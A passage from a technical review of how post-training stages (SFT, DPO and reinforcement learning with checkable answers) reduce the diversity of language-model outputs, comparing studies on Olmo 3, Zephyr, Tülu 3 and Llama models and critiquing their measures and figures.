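2. Graded rewards should narrow the choice among good answers, and more so as $\beta$ falls. They should also amplify anything else the reward slightly favors, such as agreement with the user or a confident tone.
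3. Pass/fail rewards with an effective KL penalty should leave the relative odds of right answers where the reference had them. If variety among correct answers still falls, the cause is drift during training or a model that can't match its target.
4. If the target causes a collapse, repeated runs should settle on the same answer. If drift causes it, the winner should sometimes change with the random seed.
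5. With the reward and the accuracy held equal, switching from a reverse to a forward KL penalty should restore much of the lost variety if reverse KL is the main cause. GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis predicts a small effect.
6. DPO should sometimes make preferred answers less likely, with the lost probability going to answers outside the dataset.
7. SFT on the best of several samples should narrow a model about as much as reinforcement learning on the same reward with a matching $\beta$. If it does, the strength of the selection will predict a model's variety better than the name of the objective.

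## At which training stage is diversity lost?

Few groups have tested these predictions while holding the data and starting checkpoint fixed. Most researchers take checkpoints from one pipeline, measure the variety of answers at each one, and look for the biggest drop. Different studies have found that drop at SFT, at DPO and at reinforcement learning.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made one of the first controlled comparisons of language models fine-tuned with SFT and with RLHF. For RLHF they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the usual algorithm. They also tested best-of-N sampling, which uses a reward model without further training by having it pick the best of several answers from the SFT model. The RLHF models handled inputs unlike their training data better than the SFT models did, but their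 answers varied less, both among answers to the same prompt and across prompts. Their summaries varied less in both wording and meaning. Because the comparison started from SFT, it can't show how much of the base model's variety SFT had already removed.

O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured diversity at each step of a typical training pipeline. They looked at both the spread of a model's next-token predictions and the variety of its finished answers, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. The stage at which diversity appears to be lost may therefore depend on which of the two is measured.

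By 2025, papers had attributed the loss of diversity to each stage. According to Karouzos and colleagues, O'Mahony's paper points to the reward step in creative tasks, one by Peeperkorn and colleagues points to DPO in storytelling, and one by Dang and colleagues points to SFT in reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues argue that none of these papers examined what the training data contributed.

### Three training lines from one base model

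Karouzos and colleagues made the most detailed comparison so far. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, three from the Think line, three from the Instruct line, and six RL-Zero models, which skip SFT and DPO. The 15 tasks covered summaries, code, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, stories and contested values. For the Think models, they compared only the final answers, not the reasoning. The table gives the change in average embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's level.

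| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective answers out of 16 to about 1.8. The Think line lost about 80% of its variety on XSum news summaries, TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions and PRISM's contested topics, but only 38% on geometry problems.

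Nearly all the diversity loss in the Think line happened during SFT. The SFT data was about 2.3 million answers with reasoning, from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct SFT data, about 2.2 million examples without reasoning, drew on several GPT models. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the lines to the breadth of these sources, which is what the theory of SFT predicts.

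The Instruct figure for SFT is easy to misread because that stage starts from the Think SFT checkpoint. Along the model's actual training path, diversity fell from 100 to 38 after Think SFT, rose to 62 after Instruct SFT, and then fell to 39 and 34 in the later stages. Instruct SFT therefore raised diversity relative to its starting point, and did so on 13 of the 15 tasks. This may be the study's most informative result, because the same objective, applied twice in a row, first narrowed the model's outputs sharply and then widened them. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that part of the widening could come simply from retraining a collapsed model on something new.

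DPO removed far more diversity from Instruct than from Think. Some of the gap arises because Think had little diversity left to lose, but DPO also removed a smaller share of what remained, about 11% from Think compared with 37% from Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model has collapsed, the preferred and rejected answers are both close to its usual answer and so produce only small updates. That explanation is doubtful here because the answers in the Think pairs came from two Qwen models, not from the collapsed model. Another possible explanation is that the Instruct pairs also included multi-turn conversations and answers that a GPT model had judged.

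The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 63 points on CRUXEval, where the model predicts what a program will output, but only 2 on WildBench, a set of difficult user requests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO added 21 points and reinforcement learning then removed 37.

On average, though, reinforcement learning changed diversity only slightly in the two lines, and in opposite directions. It used a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, which in theory doesn't favor any particular spread of right answers, so diversity could rise or fall. Each line is also a single training run at a single model size, and another run could well have reversed changes of 4 or 5 points. The result also doesn't carry over to RLHF, where the reward and the penalty are different.

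Both lines ended at about the same level of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that data determine when and how sharply a model narrows but not the floor it reaches, and that raising the floor will require a different algorithm. The two lines share a base model, an SFT checkpoint and much of a recipe, so they are weak evidence for a general floor.

### Reinforcement learning alone

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. This is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is nearly harmless and that SFT and DPO are to blame, because most of these models had learned very little, and a model that training has barely changed will naturally keep its variety. Their first answers on GSM8K were right 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. On HumanEval, which tests the writing of short Python functions, five of the six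 got under 3% right at the first attempt, and the base model got 1.6%.

The exception is a version trained for longer on code, which solved 66.5% of HumanEval problems at the first attempt. The embedding distance among all its answers was 0.44, slightly above the base model's 0.41. Among correct answers alone, however, the distance was 0.07, compared with 0.12 for the base model. Its narrowing is therefore visible only when the measure is restricted to correct programs.

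Karouzos and colleagues also rank the RL-Zero models by type of reward. The one with rewards for following instructions kept 99% of base diversity, the one with rewards for working code kept 88%, and the mathematics model fell in between. They conclude that more specific rewards narrow a model more. The per-task figures don't support this well:

- The instruction-following model owes its lead to CRUXEval, where its diversity doubled. Without that task it keeps 93%, less than the mathematics model's 95%.
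- The model trained on a general mix of rewards keeps only 87% over all 15 tasks, slightly less than the code model.
- The code model that trained for longer kept more diversity than the shorter run on all eight summarisation, instruction, story and value tasks. If the code reward itself caused the loss, more training should have deepened it.

### Does writing out the reasoning narrow the answers?

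The written-out reasoning could be what makes the Think models' answers alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the model answer at once by inserting an empty reasoning block. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and by 32 on HumanEval, but they report that diversity did not recover on any task. They attribute the collapse to the model's weights.

The paper's figures support this for most tasks. On GSM8K the embedding distance went from 0.051 to 0.052, and on HumanEval it fell. But it rose for summaries. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, it doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it also rose by a wide margin on both news datasets. The summaries also got much worse. Without reasoning, the share of the Think model's TL;DR summaries that an AI judge preferred to the reference summary fell from 38% to 13%, so the added variety may be mostly bad summaries.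 The model had also never trained to answer with an empty reasoning block, so the test doesn't show how it would behave if it had learned to answer directly.

### Variety among good answers

A fall in diversity can simply mean that a model makes fewer mistakes. If half of a base model's answers are wrong in different ways, training that removes those errors will make it look less varied, even if its right answers differ from one another as much as before.

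Karouzos and colleagues separated real narrowing from the removal of wrong answers on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured the embedding distance among all answers and among only the correct ones. For example, if the distance falls by 0.10 among all answers and by 0.06 among correct ones, 60% of the drop counts as real narrowing and the rest as removed errors. They estimated the real share at 83% on IFEval (which tests exact formatting instructions), 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval (both sets of Python tasks).

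These shares are rough. In the paper's table for MBPP, the distance falls from 0.291 in the base model to 0.089 in Think over all answers, and from 0.196 to 0.064 among correct ones. By those figures, 65% of the drop is real narrowing, rather than 38%. The calculation also leaves out any prompt on which a model got fewer than two answers right, so the base model's figure covers fewer prompts, and probably easier ones.

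Losing diversity makes majority voting less useful. Taking the majority answer from 16 samples raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4. Think had less to gain because it was already right 93% of the time, but 16 nearly identical answers also provide little independent evidence.

Shypula and colleagues went further by including quality in their measure of diversity. They wrote 108 open-ended programming prompts, each describing an input format without saying what the program should do, and sampled 32 programs per prompt. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input and returned something, and two valid programs counted as different if their outputs differed on at least one input. Because they ran the programs, they didn't need an AI judge to decide whether two answers had the same meaning. They compared base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning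 models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, including the Tülu models built on them.

Comparing embeddings without regard to validity gave the familiar result. On code, SFT made no significant difference to the base model's diversity, DPO models scored 1.5 standard deviations below SFT models, and models that had also gone through reinforcement learning scored 2.3 below. Counting only valid programs as useful variety reversed the order. Every type of post-trained model scored above the base model, and the reinforcement learning models scored 2.5 standard deviations above the SFT models. DPO's advantage over SFT was small and not statistically significant.

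The reversal happens because the preference-tuned models wrote many more programs that ran. Among the programs that ran, they repeated themselves more than the SFT models did, but a user who makes 32 attempts would still get more different working programs from the preference-tuned model.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because Shypula and colleagues label each model by the last and strongest method in its pipeline, and the Tülu 3 reinforcement learning models had already been through DPO. DPO and reinforcement learning models did not differ significantly in the direct comparison on code, either on the embedding measure or in the number of valid programs.

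For stories, an AI judge rated the quality of each text and the similarity of each pair. Each pair's score was the product of its two quality ratings and the difference between the stories. Two stories of quality 0.5 that differ by 0.6 score 0.15, while two of quality 0.9 that differ by 0.3 score 0.24. Preference-tuned models again scored higher than SFT models. When quality was left out, they scored well below SFT models, which in turn scored well below base models. Because higher quality can make up for similarity in this formula, it suits someone who wants a few good drafts but not someone worried that every story will be alike.

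### The Zephyr and Tülu 3 chains

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) attributes the loss of diversity to DPO. Its main evidence comes from Zephyr, an older open model trained from Mistral-7B with one SFT stage and one DPO stage. The DPO stage used about 60,000 preference pairs and $\beta = 0.1$. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions at temperature 1.0 and grouped answers that shared enough pairs of neighbouring characters. The single-cluster rate is the share of questions for which all ten answers fell into one group. Liu repeated the test on Tülu 3, whose last checkpoint comes after both DPO and RLVR.

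| | Base | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, single-cluster rate | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Zephyr, mean number of clusters | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Tülu 3, single-cluster rate | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Tülu 3, mean number of clusters | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

Liu concludes from the first row that SFT preserves diversity and DPO drives the collapse. But 1.5% and 4.0% of 200 questions are three and eight questions, so this conclusion rests on a difference of five. The mean number of clusters, which uses all 200 questions, fell by 0.65 at SFT and 0.62 at DPO. By this measure, both stages reduced diversity by about the same amount.

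The Tülu 3 results contradict the claim more directly. The final model's single-cluster rate of 0.5% represents just one question. The mean number of clusters fell at SFT and then rose again, and the final model did not differ significantly from the base model. Liu concludes from this that the severity of diversity loss depends on the training recipe, which is a safer conclusion than the one about DPO. No checkpoint between DPO and RLVR was tested, so either stage could have caused the recovery.

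Both chains changed little compared with Qwen3-14B, where the mean number of clusters fell from 9.26 in the base model to 3.58 in the post-trained model and the single-cluster rate rose from 1.0% to 28.5%. This drop was the largest in the study, but outside researchers can't tell which stage caused it because Qwen's developers haven't released an SFT-only checkpoint.

Liu also found that token entropy in the Zephyr chain fell from 1.175 in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO. On average, the final model kept 66% of its token entropy and 86% of its clusters, so the variety of answers fell less than token-level uncertainty. Liu describes the opposite pattern, a decoupling in which DPO collapses the variety of answers but leaves two thirds of the token-level uncertainty. Only the single-cluster rate, which involves eight questions, suggests such a collapse.

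A narrower version of the claim has better support. On 40% of the 790 TruthfulQA questions, all ten answers sampled from a post-trained model fell into a single cluster. Comparing the sampled answers on those questions doesn't help identify the wrong ones. Token entropy still helped slightly, since a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

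### Why the verdicts conflict

Whether preference training appears to reduce diversity can depend on the measure, even when every method starts from the same checkpoint. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) trained one LLaMA-7B SFT model further with four preference methods (PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO). Their overall diversity score, an average of three measures, was similar for all methods. The embedding measure on its own was generally lower after preference training than after SFT.

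| Study | Models | Measure | Where diversity falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | SFT and RLHF models | Wording and meaning | RLHF |
| O'Mahony and colleagues | One controlled pipeline | Token predictions and answers | Depends on the measure |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 Think | Embedding distance | SFT |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 Instruct | Embedding distance | DPO, after an SFT stage that raised it |
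| Liu | Zephyr | Single-cluster rate | Mostly DPO |
| Liu | Zephyr | Mean number of clusters | SFT and DPO equally |
| Liu | Tülu 3 | Mean number of clusters | SFT, then a partial recovery |
| Shypula and colleagues | Llama families, code | Embedding distance | DPO and RL |
| Shypula and colleagues | Llama families, code | Distinct valid programs | Nowhere; it rises |
| Janiak and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | Embedding distance | Preference training in general |
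| Janiak and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | Average of three measures | No clear difference |

No single stage accounts for the loss of diversity in every row. Some of the disagreement arises because the models and data differ from row to row. But Zephyr, LLaMA-7B and the Llama code models each appear twice with different results, and in those cases the choice of measure alone accounts for the difference.

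Measures of wording and meaning can move in opposite directions. In stories written by Olmo 3, the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher who counted only word sequences would report that post-training more than tripled the variety of the stories. Averaging the two kinds of measure, as Janiak and colleagues did, can hide a loss in one when the other rises.

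The single-cluster rate also depends on the clustering method and the limit on answer length. It rose from 40% to 79% when Liu grouped the 790 sets of answers by embedding instead of by shared characters. On 50 questions put to Qwen3-14B, it was 32% with a limit of 40 tokens and 8% with a limit of 200. One of Liu's checks also casts doubt on the measurements themselves. The reported rate rises from 28% to 55% as the similarity required to merge two answers goes from 0.3 to 0.5, but a stricter requirement should merge fewer answers and lower the rate.

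Temperature changes the size of the effect. In Liu's test on 50 questions, raising it from 0.3 to 1.5 lowered the single-cluster rate from 62% to 38%. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model's embedding distance was 11% lower at their common temperature of 0.6 than at the model's recommended settings. That difference is far too small to explain a 62% drop at SFT, but it is larger than the average change at any reinforcement learning stage or at DPO in the Think line. A different sampling setting could therefore plausibly change the conclusions about those stages.

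The prompt format can also make the base model look more diverse. Post-trained models usually receive prompts in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks the user's and the assistant's turns, while base models often get plain text. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Format* that chat templates themselves reduce diversity. If researchers prompt the base model with plain text and the SFT model with a template, part of the drop they measure at SFT comes from the template. Shypula and colleagues avoided one version of this problem by using three prompt styles and comparing models only within the same style.

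## Is the training data or the objective responsible for lost diversity?

Each stage changes both the data and the objective, so several experiments hold one fixed and vary the other. Researchers have also tested whether the base model already favors a few answers and post-training only brings this out.

### Convergence in the base model

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that models learn their most common answers during pretraining. They first sampled answers from the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 checkpoints, 50 for each of 100 open-ended prompts. The table gives the average cosine similarity between answers to the same prompt, so higher figures mean less variety.

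| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that most of the convergence is in place before preference training begins, and that later stages add only a little. That understates DPO's effect on Tülu 3. DPO removed about a third of the embedding distance left after SFT in both Tülu models, and 13% to 15% in the Olmo models. The table leaves out base models because they need special prompting to answer questions, so it can't show how much variety SFT removed. The prompts came from a set already known to produce similar answers, which probably makes all the figures higher than they would be for ordinary requests.

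The more informative experiments kept the base model and the SFT objective fixed and changed a few training examples. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 examples from LIMA, a small instruction dataset without metaphors, plus 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images the model later produced most often for them. The trained model still used certain images far more than others, such as a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia. On average, the most common image for a topic appeared in 39% of 100 samples. Since the added examples taught only a format, these preferences almost certainly came from pretraining.

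They then added one metaphor for each test topic and trained again, using a different kind of image in each run:

- When the added image was already the model's favorite, it appeared in 48% to 92% of samples.
- When it was the sixth most common, it appeared in 1% to 12%.
- When it was an implausible food image, such as time as a sandwich, it never appeared, even though the test prompt was identical to the training prompt.

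Training all the model's weights, instead of a small set of added ones, also gave 0% for the food images. Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT data can amplify convergence but can't introduce it.

Fortier and colleagues' own follow-up contradicts the second half of that claim. When they repeated the sandwich metaphor in the training data, the model began to use it after five to seven copies, less than 1% of a dataset of about 1,000 examples. A production dataset in which one or two teacher models wrote millions of answers could easily repeat a teacher's most common ideas more often than that. The experiment supports a much weaker claim, that a single odd example has little effect. It also covers only one base model and five topics in one very formulaic task. The researchers acknowledge these limits and say they did not test broad changes to the SFT data.

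They also found convergence without further training. The Llama base model gave varied completions of "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". Adding "Sure! Happy to help." before the prompt made 87% of its completions compare time to a river. With the same opening, 85% of completions from the Olmo 3 base model and 76% from the Qwen3 base model compared time to a thief.

When the prompt gave three well-known metaphors as examples, 99% of the base model's metaphors for time used a river or a thief. When it gave three less conventional ones, only 29% did, and the rest used 26 other images. The base model's output can therefore be narrow or varied depending on the context, so post-training data could determine which becomes the default. Post-training can also change the most common image. The Olmo 3 base model most often compared time to a thief, but the published samples from its SFT, DPO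 and final checkpoints all compare time to a river.

Some of the convergence in base models may come from other models' post-training, because modern pretraining text often includes instruction data and answers written by chatbots. Fortier and colleagues suggest that such data may be why Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge.

### Different data, same SFT loss

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of the data's effect. They fine-tuned a model with 2.5 billion parameters on equal-sized sets of about 200,000 stories from SimpleStories, a synthetic collection with labelled topics. Each set was spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. A judge model then labelled the topics of the stories each trained model wrote. With ordinary SFT, the variety of topics in the output rose with the variety in the data. The same happened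 when they varied the number of narrative personas, as the theory of SFT predicts.

Springer and colleagues also found that training on more of Tülu 3's SFT data made their models' stories less varied. Across model sizes and training settings, the models that fitted the post-training data best produced the least varied outputs. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found that larger base models produce more varied outputs than smaller ones, while larger instruction-tuned models produce less varied outputs. This could be partly because larger models can fit narrow data more closely.

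More data had the opposite effect in Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, because the data came from many different people. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

$$C(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)^2$$

A model's collision probability is the chance that two of its answers to the same prompt match. It is 0.46 for a model that names apples, pears and figs with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and about 0.96 for one that names apples 98% of the time. The collision gap is the model's collision probability minus that of the target, the population whose answers the model should reproduce. A positive gap indicates collapse, and a negative gap indicates too much variety. Dividing the model's collision probability by the target's gives 1 when the two are equal and 2 when the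 model has half as many effective choices as the target. Long answers almost never match exactly, so for them the measure uses the average of a similarity score $k$ between 0 and 1.

Their theorem limits the gap for any target $p$ and model $q$:

$$|C_k(p) - C_k(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

The proof treats $C_k$ as an average over pairs of answers. Because the similarity score is between 0 and 1, the target's average and the model's differ by at most the total variation distance between their distributions of pairs. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between the two distributions. This divergence is twice the divergence for single answers, so the bound is the square root of the single-answer KL divergence.

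The right-hand side of the bound contains the forward KL that SFT minimises. If SFT brings it down to 0.01, the gap can be at most 0.1. The bound is useless once the divergence reaches 1, because the gap can never exceed 1. Divergence adds up over tokens, so an average of 0.01 per token reaches 1 after 100 tokens. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will get close to the target.

With limited data, random error tends to make models look collapsed. Suppose the target is an even split between two answers, and half the training runs end at 60/40 and half at 40/60. The runs are right on average, but each has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50. Systematic errors can make outputs either more or less diverse, so Skobelev and colleagues conclude that SFT has no built-in tendency toward collapse.

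They tested this by fine-tuning four small instruction-tuned models on individual people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and gave a question with its answer options. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had typical collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was already close to 1, but a little fine-tuning raised its ratio to as much as 2.2. Beyond about 3,000 examples, the ratio stayed within 10% of 1 for all 12 combinations of model and survey.

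The answer distributions also moved much closer to the human ones. A matching collision ratio alone wouldn't show this, since a 70/30 split and a 30/70 split have the same collision probability. In a second experiment, on human solutions to programming problems, two models started out with more varied solutions than the human programmers and two with less varied ones. Fine-tuning moved all four toward the human level.

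These models had already been through post-training, so the survey result shows that SFT can reverse an earlier loss of variety. Doing so required many people's answers to the same question, which is unusual for SFT data. The answers were also single choices from a list, which are far easier to learn than the range of possible essays.

Diversity has been harder to restore in longer texts. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) used 1,477 mathematics problems from a school curriculum and 3,021 teacher comments on student essays. They trained two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on roughly half of this material and tested them on the rest. SFT lowered the average embedding similarity of the outputs by 21%, but the outputs were still 30% more alike than the human texts. After SFT, about 96% of the generated mathematics problems still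 asked students to compute something or to construct something such as a graph.

The amount of data may explain part of the difference from the survey study, since these training sets were smaller than the size at which that study's models stabilized. The similarity of Qwen's essay comments did fall to about the human level (0.249, compared with 0.246 for the teachers). But after SFT the models repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as the teachers, and only about 75% of their comments met the study's standard for accuracy and relevance.

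Tan and colleagues also trained the same models with DPO, using the human texts as preferred answers and model outputs as rejected ones. DPO lowered embedding similarity by 16%, compared with 21% for SFT. This is one of the few comparisons that change the objective but keep the preferred answers the same. The difference is small, although DPO also learns from the rejected answers.

### Different pairs, same DPO loss

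Preference data may itself be biased. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute mode collapse to typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. They report finding this bias in preference datasets. According to Skobelev and colleagues, Zhang and Yu's team found that raters favor answers to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the answers are equally correct.

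The tilted optimum shows why a slight bias could matter. Suppose the reward contains a small bonus for familiarity, $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, in addition to the reward for quality, $r(y)$. The best possible model then becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Without the bonus, three equally good answers with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would keep those probabilities. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 2 and the probability of the most common answer rises to 0.66. If $\beta$ falls to 0.01, the exponent is 11 and that probability rises to more than 0.99. Zhang and colleagues present typicality bias as a cause in the data instead of the algorithm, but its effect depends on both, because the strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$, determines how much the raters' bias, $\alpha$, matters. Since SFT doesn't use these ratings,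 typicality bias can't directly explain variety lost at that stage.

Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, changed the preference pairs and left the DPO loss alone. Their method, ReDiPO, starts from an ordinary instruction-tuned model and its base model:

1. It samples 16 answers to each prompt from both models, and the instruction-tuned model rewrites the base model's answers in its own style while keeping their content.
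2. A safety judge and a reward model remove unsafe and poor answers.
3. It pairs answers with similar reward scores and marks as preferred the one that differs more from its nearest neighbor among all the answers.
4. It keeps the quarter of the pairs with the largest difference in this respect and trains on them with standard DPO.

The table shows results on NoveltyBench, which counts how many of ten answers are meaningfully different. Plain DPO used pairs chosen by reward alone. DivPO, an earlier method, also builds pairs for diversity, but it measures diversity by how improbable an answer is.

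| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | After plain DPO | After DivPO | After ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

ReDiPO raised variety by 134%, 33% and 44%, recovering 55% to 72% of the gap to the base model. On Llama, training with the same loss from the same starting checkpoint lowered variety by 29% with one set of preference pairs and raised it by 44% with another. After plain DPO, Llama answered a request for a combat sport with the same sentence naming boxing all ten times.

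An ablation on Olmo 3 shows that the choice of pairs produced most of the gain. When Samuel and colleagues kept the filtered answers but paired them at random, the score was 5.76, barely above the starting 5.57. Without the rewriting step, it was 6.64. The method lowered Llama's accuracy on IFEval's formatting instructions from 74% to 68%, although plain DPO lowered it further, to 65%. The experiments cover only small models, with one training run per result.

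### Same data, different loss

The loss also matters when the data stay fixed. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration. Ordinary SFT raises the score of the next token in the example and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its probability. The paper's method, GEM, lowers the scores of tokens the model favors more than ordinary SFT does, and those of rare tokens less. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the example contains the third. Ordinary SFT lowers the fourth token's score by 0.10 times the learning rate, while GEM, with the paper's setting, lowers it by 0.06 times the learning rate.

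Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the same dataset gave the following results:

| | Ordinary SFT | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the output distribution | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| HumanEval, average success per attempt | 32.7% | 32.6% |
| HumanEval, at least one success in 100 attempts | 75.5% | 82.5% |
| Average drop on six general benchmarks | 1.5 points | 0.3 points |

Sampling an ordinary SFT model at a higher temperature might provide some of this gain without a new loss. In theory, GEM's best possible model gives each token a probability proportional to $p^{0.7}$, where $p$ is its probability in the data. A perfectly trained SFT model sampled at a temperature of 1.43 would have the same distribution. Real models fall short of that ideal, and GEM kept its accuracy on single attempts, which a higher temperature often lowers. But comparing the two losses at the same temperature probably favors GEM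 on measures of variety.

Annotation-anchored training, the remedy that Springer and colleagues propose, changes what the model learns to condition on. During pretraining, short tags describing topic, setting and other content precede each passage. During SFT, the model sees a prompt, then tags, then the answer, but the loss ignores the tags. The model thus learns how to write an answer for given tags without learning which tags the SFT data favor. When it answers a new prompt, it first generates its own tags. The target is

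$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\, Q(y \mid x, z)$$

where $z$ is a set of tags, $R$ is the distribution of tags learned in pretraining and $Q$ is the way of answering learned in SFT.

For stories from the 2.5-billion-parameter model, the semantic entropy score was 8.56 for the ordinary base model, 6.88 after standard SFT and 8.30 after anchored training. Anchoring closed about 85% of the gap, cutting the loss of entropy to about a sixth. By the same calculation, it closed 73% of the gap at 0.6 billion parameters and 56% at 1 billion, so the headline figure comes from the model size where anchoring worked best. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

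When Springer and colleagues had the 2.5-billion-parameter model answer without tags, the score fell to 7.01, close to standard SFT. In the SimpleStories test, anchored models also depended much less on how varied the data were. Changing which parts of the text the loss covers can therefore change variety a great deal, even with the same SFT examples and basic loss. But the method requires pretraining with tags, which makes it impractical for existing models. Adding the tags only at the SFT stage recovered much less of the lost diversity.

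Gains on these measures may also overstate how much variety returns. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined the emotional arcs and openings of stories and found that both still collapsed in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity.

### Prompts and chat templates

Prompts can recover some variety without further training. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes countering typicality bias by asking the model for several answers together with their probabilities. If this works, the model must still be able to produce answers it rarely gives by default.

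Much of the benefit may simply come from asking for several answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the technique with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, the technique raised Llama 8B's coverage from 92.4% to 93.8% but lowered GPT-4o's from 92.8% to 87.2%. With a different prompt layout, it helped both models.

In Tan and colleagues' study, verbalized sampling lowered the similarity of GPT-5.2's mathematics problems from 0.65 to 0.39, close to 0.35 for the human set. But across models, prompts asking for diversity reduced the share of plain computation problems only from 81% to 64%, compared with 49% in the human set. Springer and colleagues found that asking for several stories at once raised variety, but not to the base model's level. These results are consistent with Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes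 at the time of use can't fully solve the problem.

*The Price of Format* found that chat templates reduce the diversity of a model's answers, which remain similar even at high temperatures. This is probably because every SFT example used the template, so the template cues the kind of answer the model learned during SFT. The opening "Sure! Happy to help." had a similar effect on base models that had not been through SFT.

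### Causal evidence and correlation

The SimpleStories test gives causal evidence about SFT data, ReDiPO's random-pair ablation gives it about preference pairs, and GEM gives it about the loss function. The metaphor experiments show causally that a few examples can strengthen an existing preference. Other results are correlational, including the drops in diversity measured from stage to stage, the link between model size and collapse, and the overlap between the most common answers of a base model and those of its post-trained version.

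Even the causal results mostly show what can change diversity, not what reduced it in released models. ReDiPO's success doesn't prove that ordinary preference pairs caused the original drop in diversity, and GEM's success doesn't prove that the ordinary SFT loss function did. The evidence that data can reduce diversity is more direct, because training on narrower stories produced narrower models and training on reward-selected pairs made Llama's outputs less varied.

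None of these studies trained the same starting checkpoint with several objectives on each of several datasets, so they can't show how much of the lost diversity comes from the data and how much from the objective. The objective alone doesn't predict whether diversity will fall, since SFT and DPO each reduced it with some data and increased it with other data.

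## Does reinforcement learning on checkable answers narrow the range of solutions?

Changing the training data while keeping the objective fixed is harder for RLVR than for SFT or DPO, because the model generates its own training answers. Researchers have therefore tracked how models change during RLVR, mostly with three measures: token entropy, pass@k and, on tasks where a program can list every valid solution, the share of those solutions that the model finds. These measures can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

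### How an update lowers token entropy

At each position in the text, the network gives every token $a$ a score $z_a$, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities $\pi(a)$. PPO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods, which raise the scores of tokens with a positive advantage and lower the scores of tokens with a negative one. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, work out what this does to the entropy $H$. For a small update,

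$$\Delta H \approx -\text{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(a),\; \Delta z_a\big)$$

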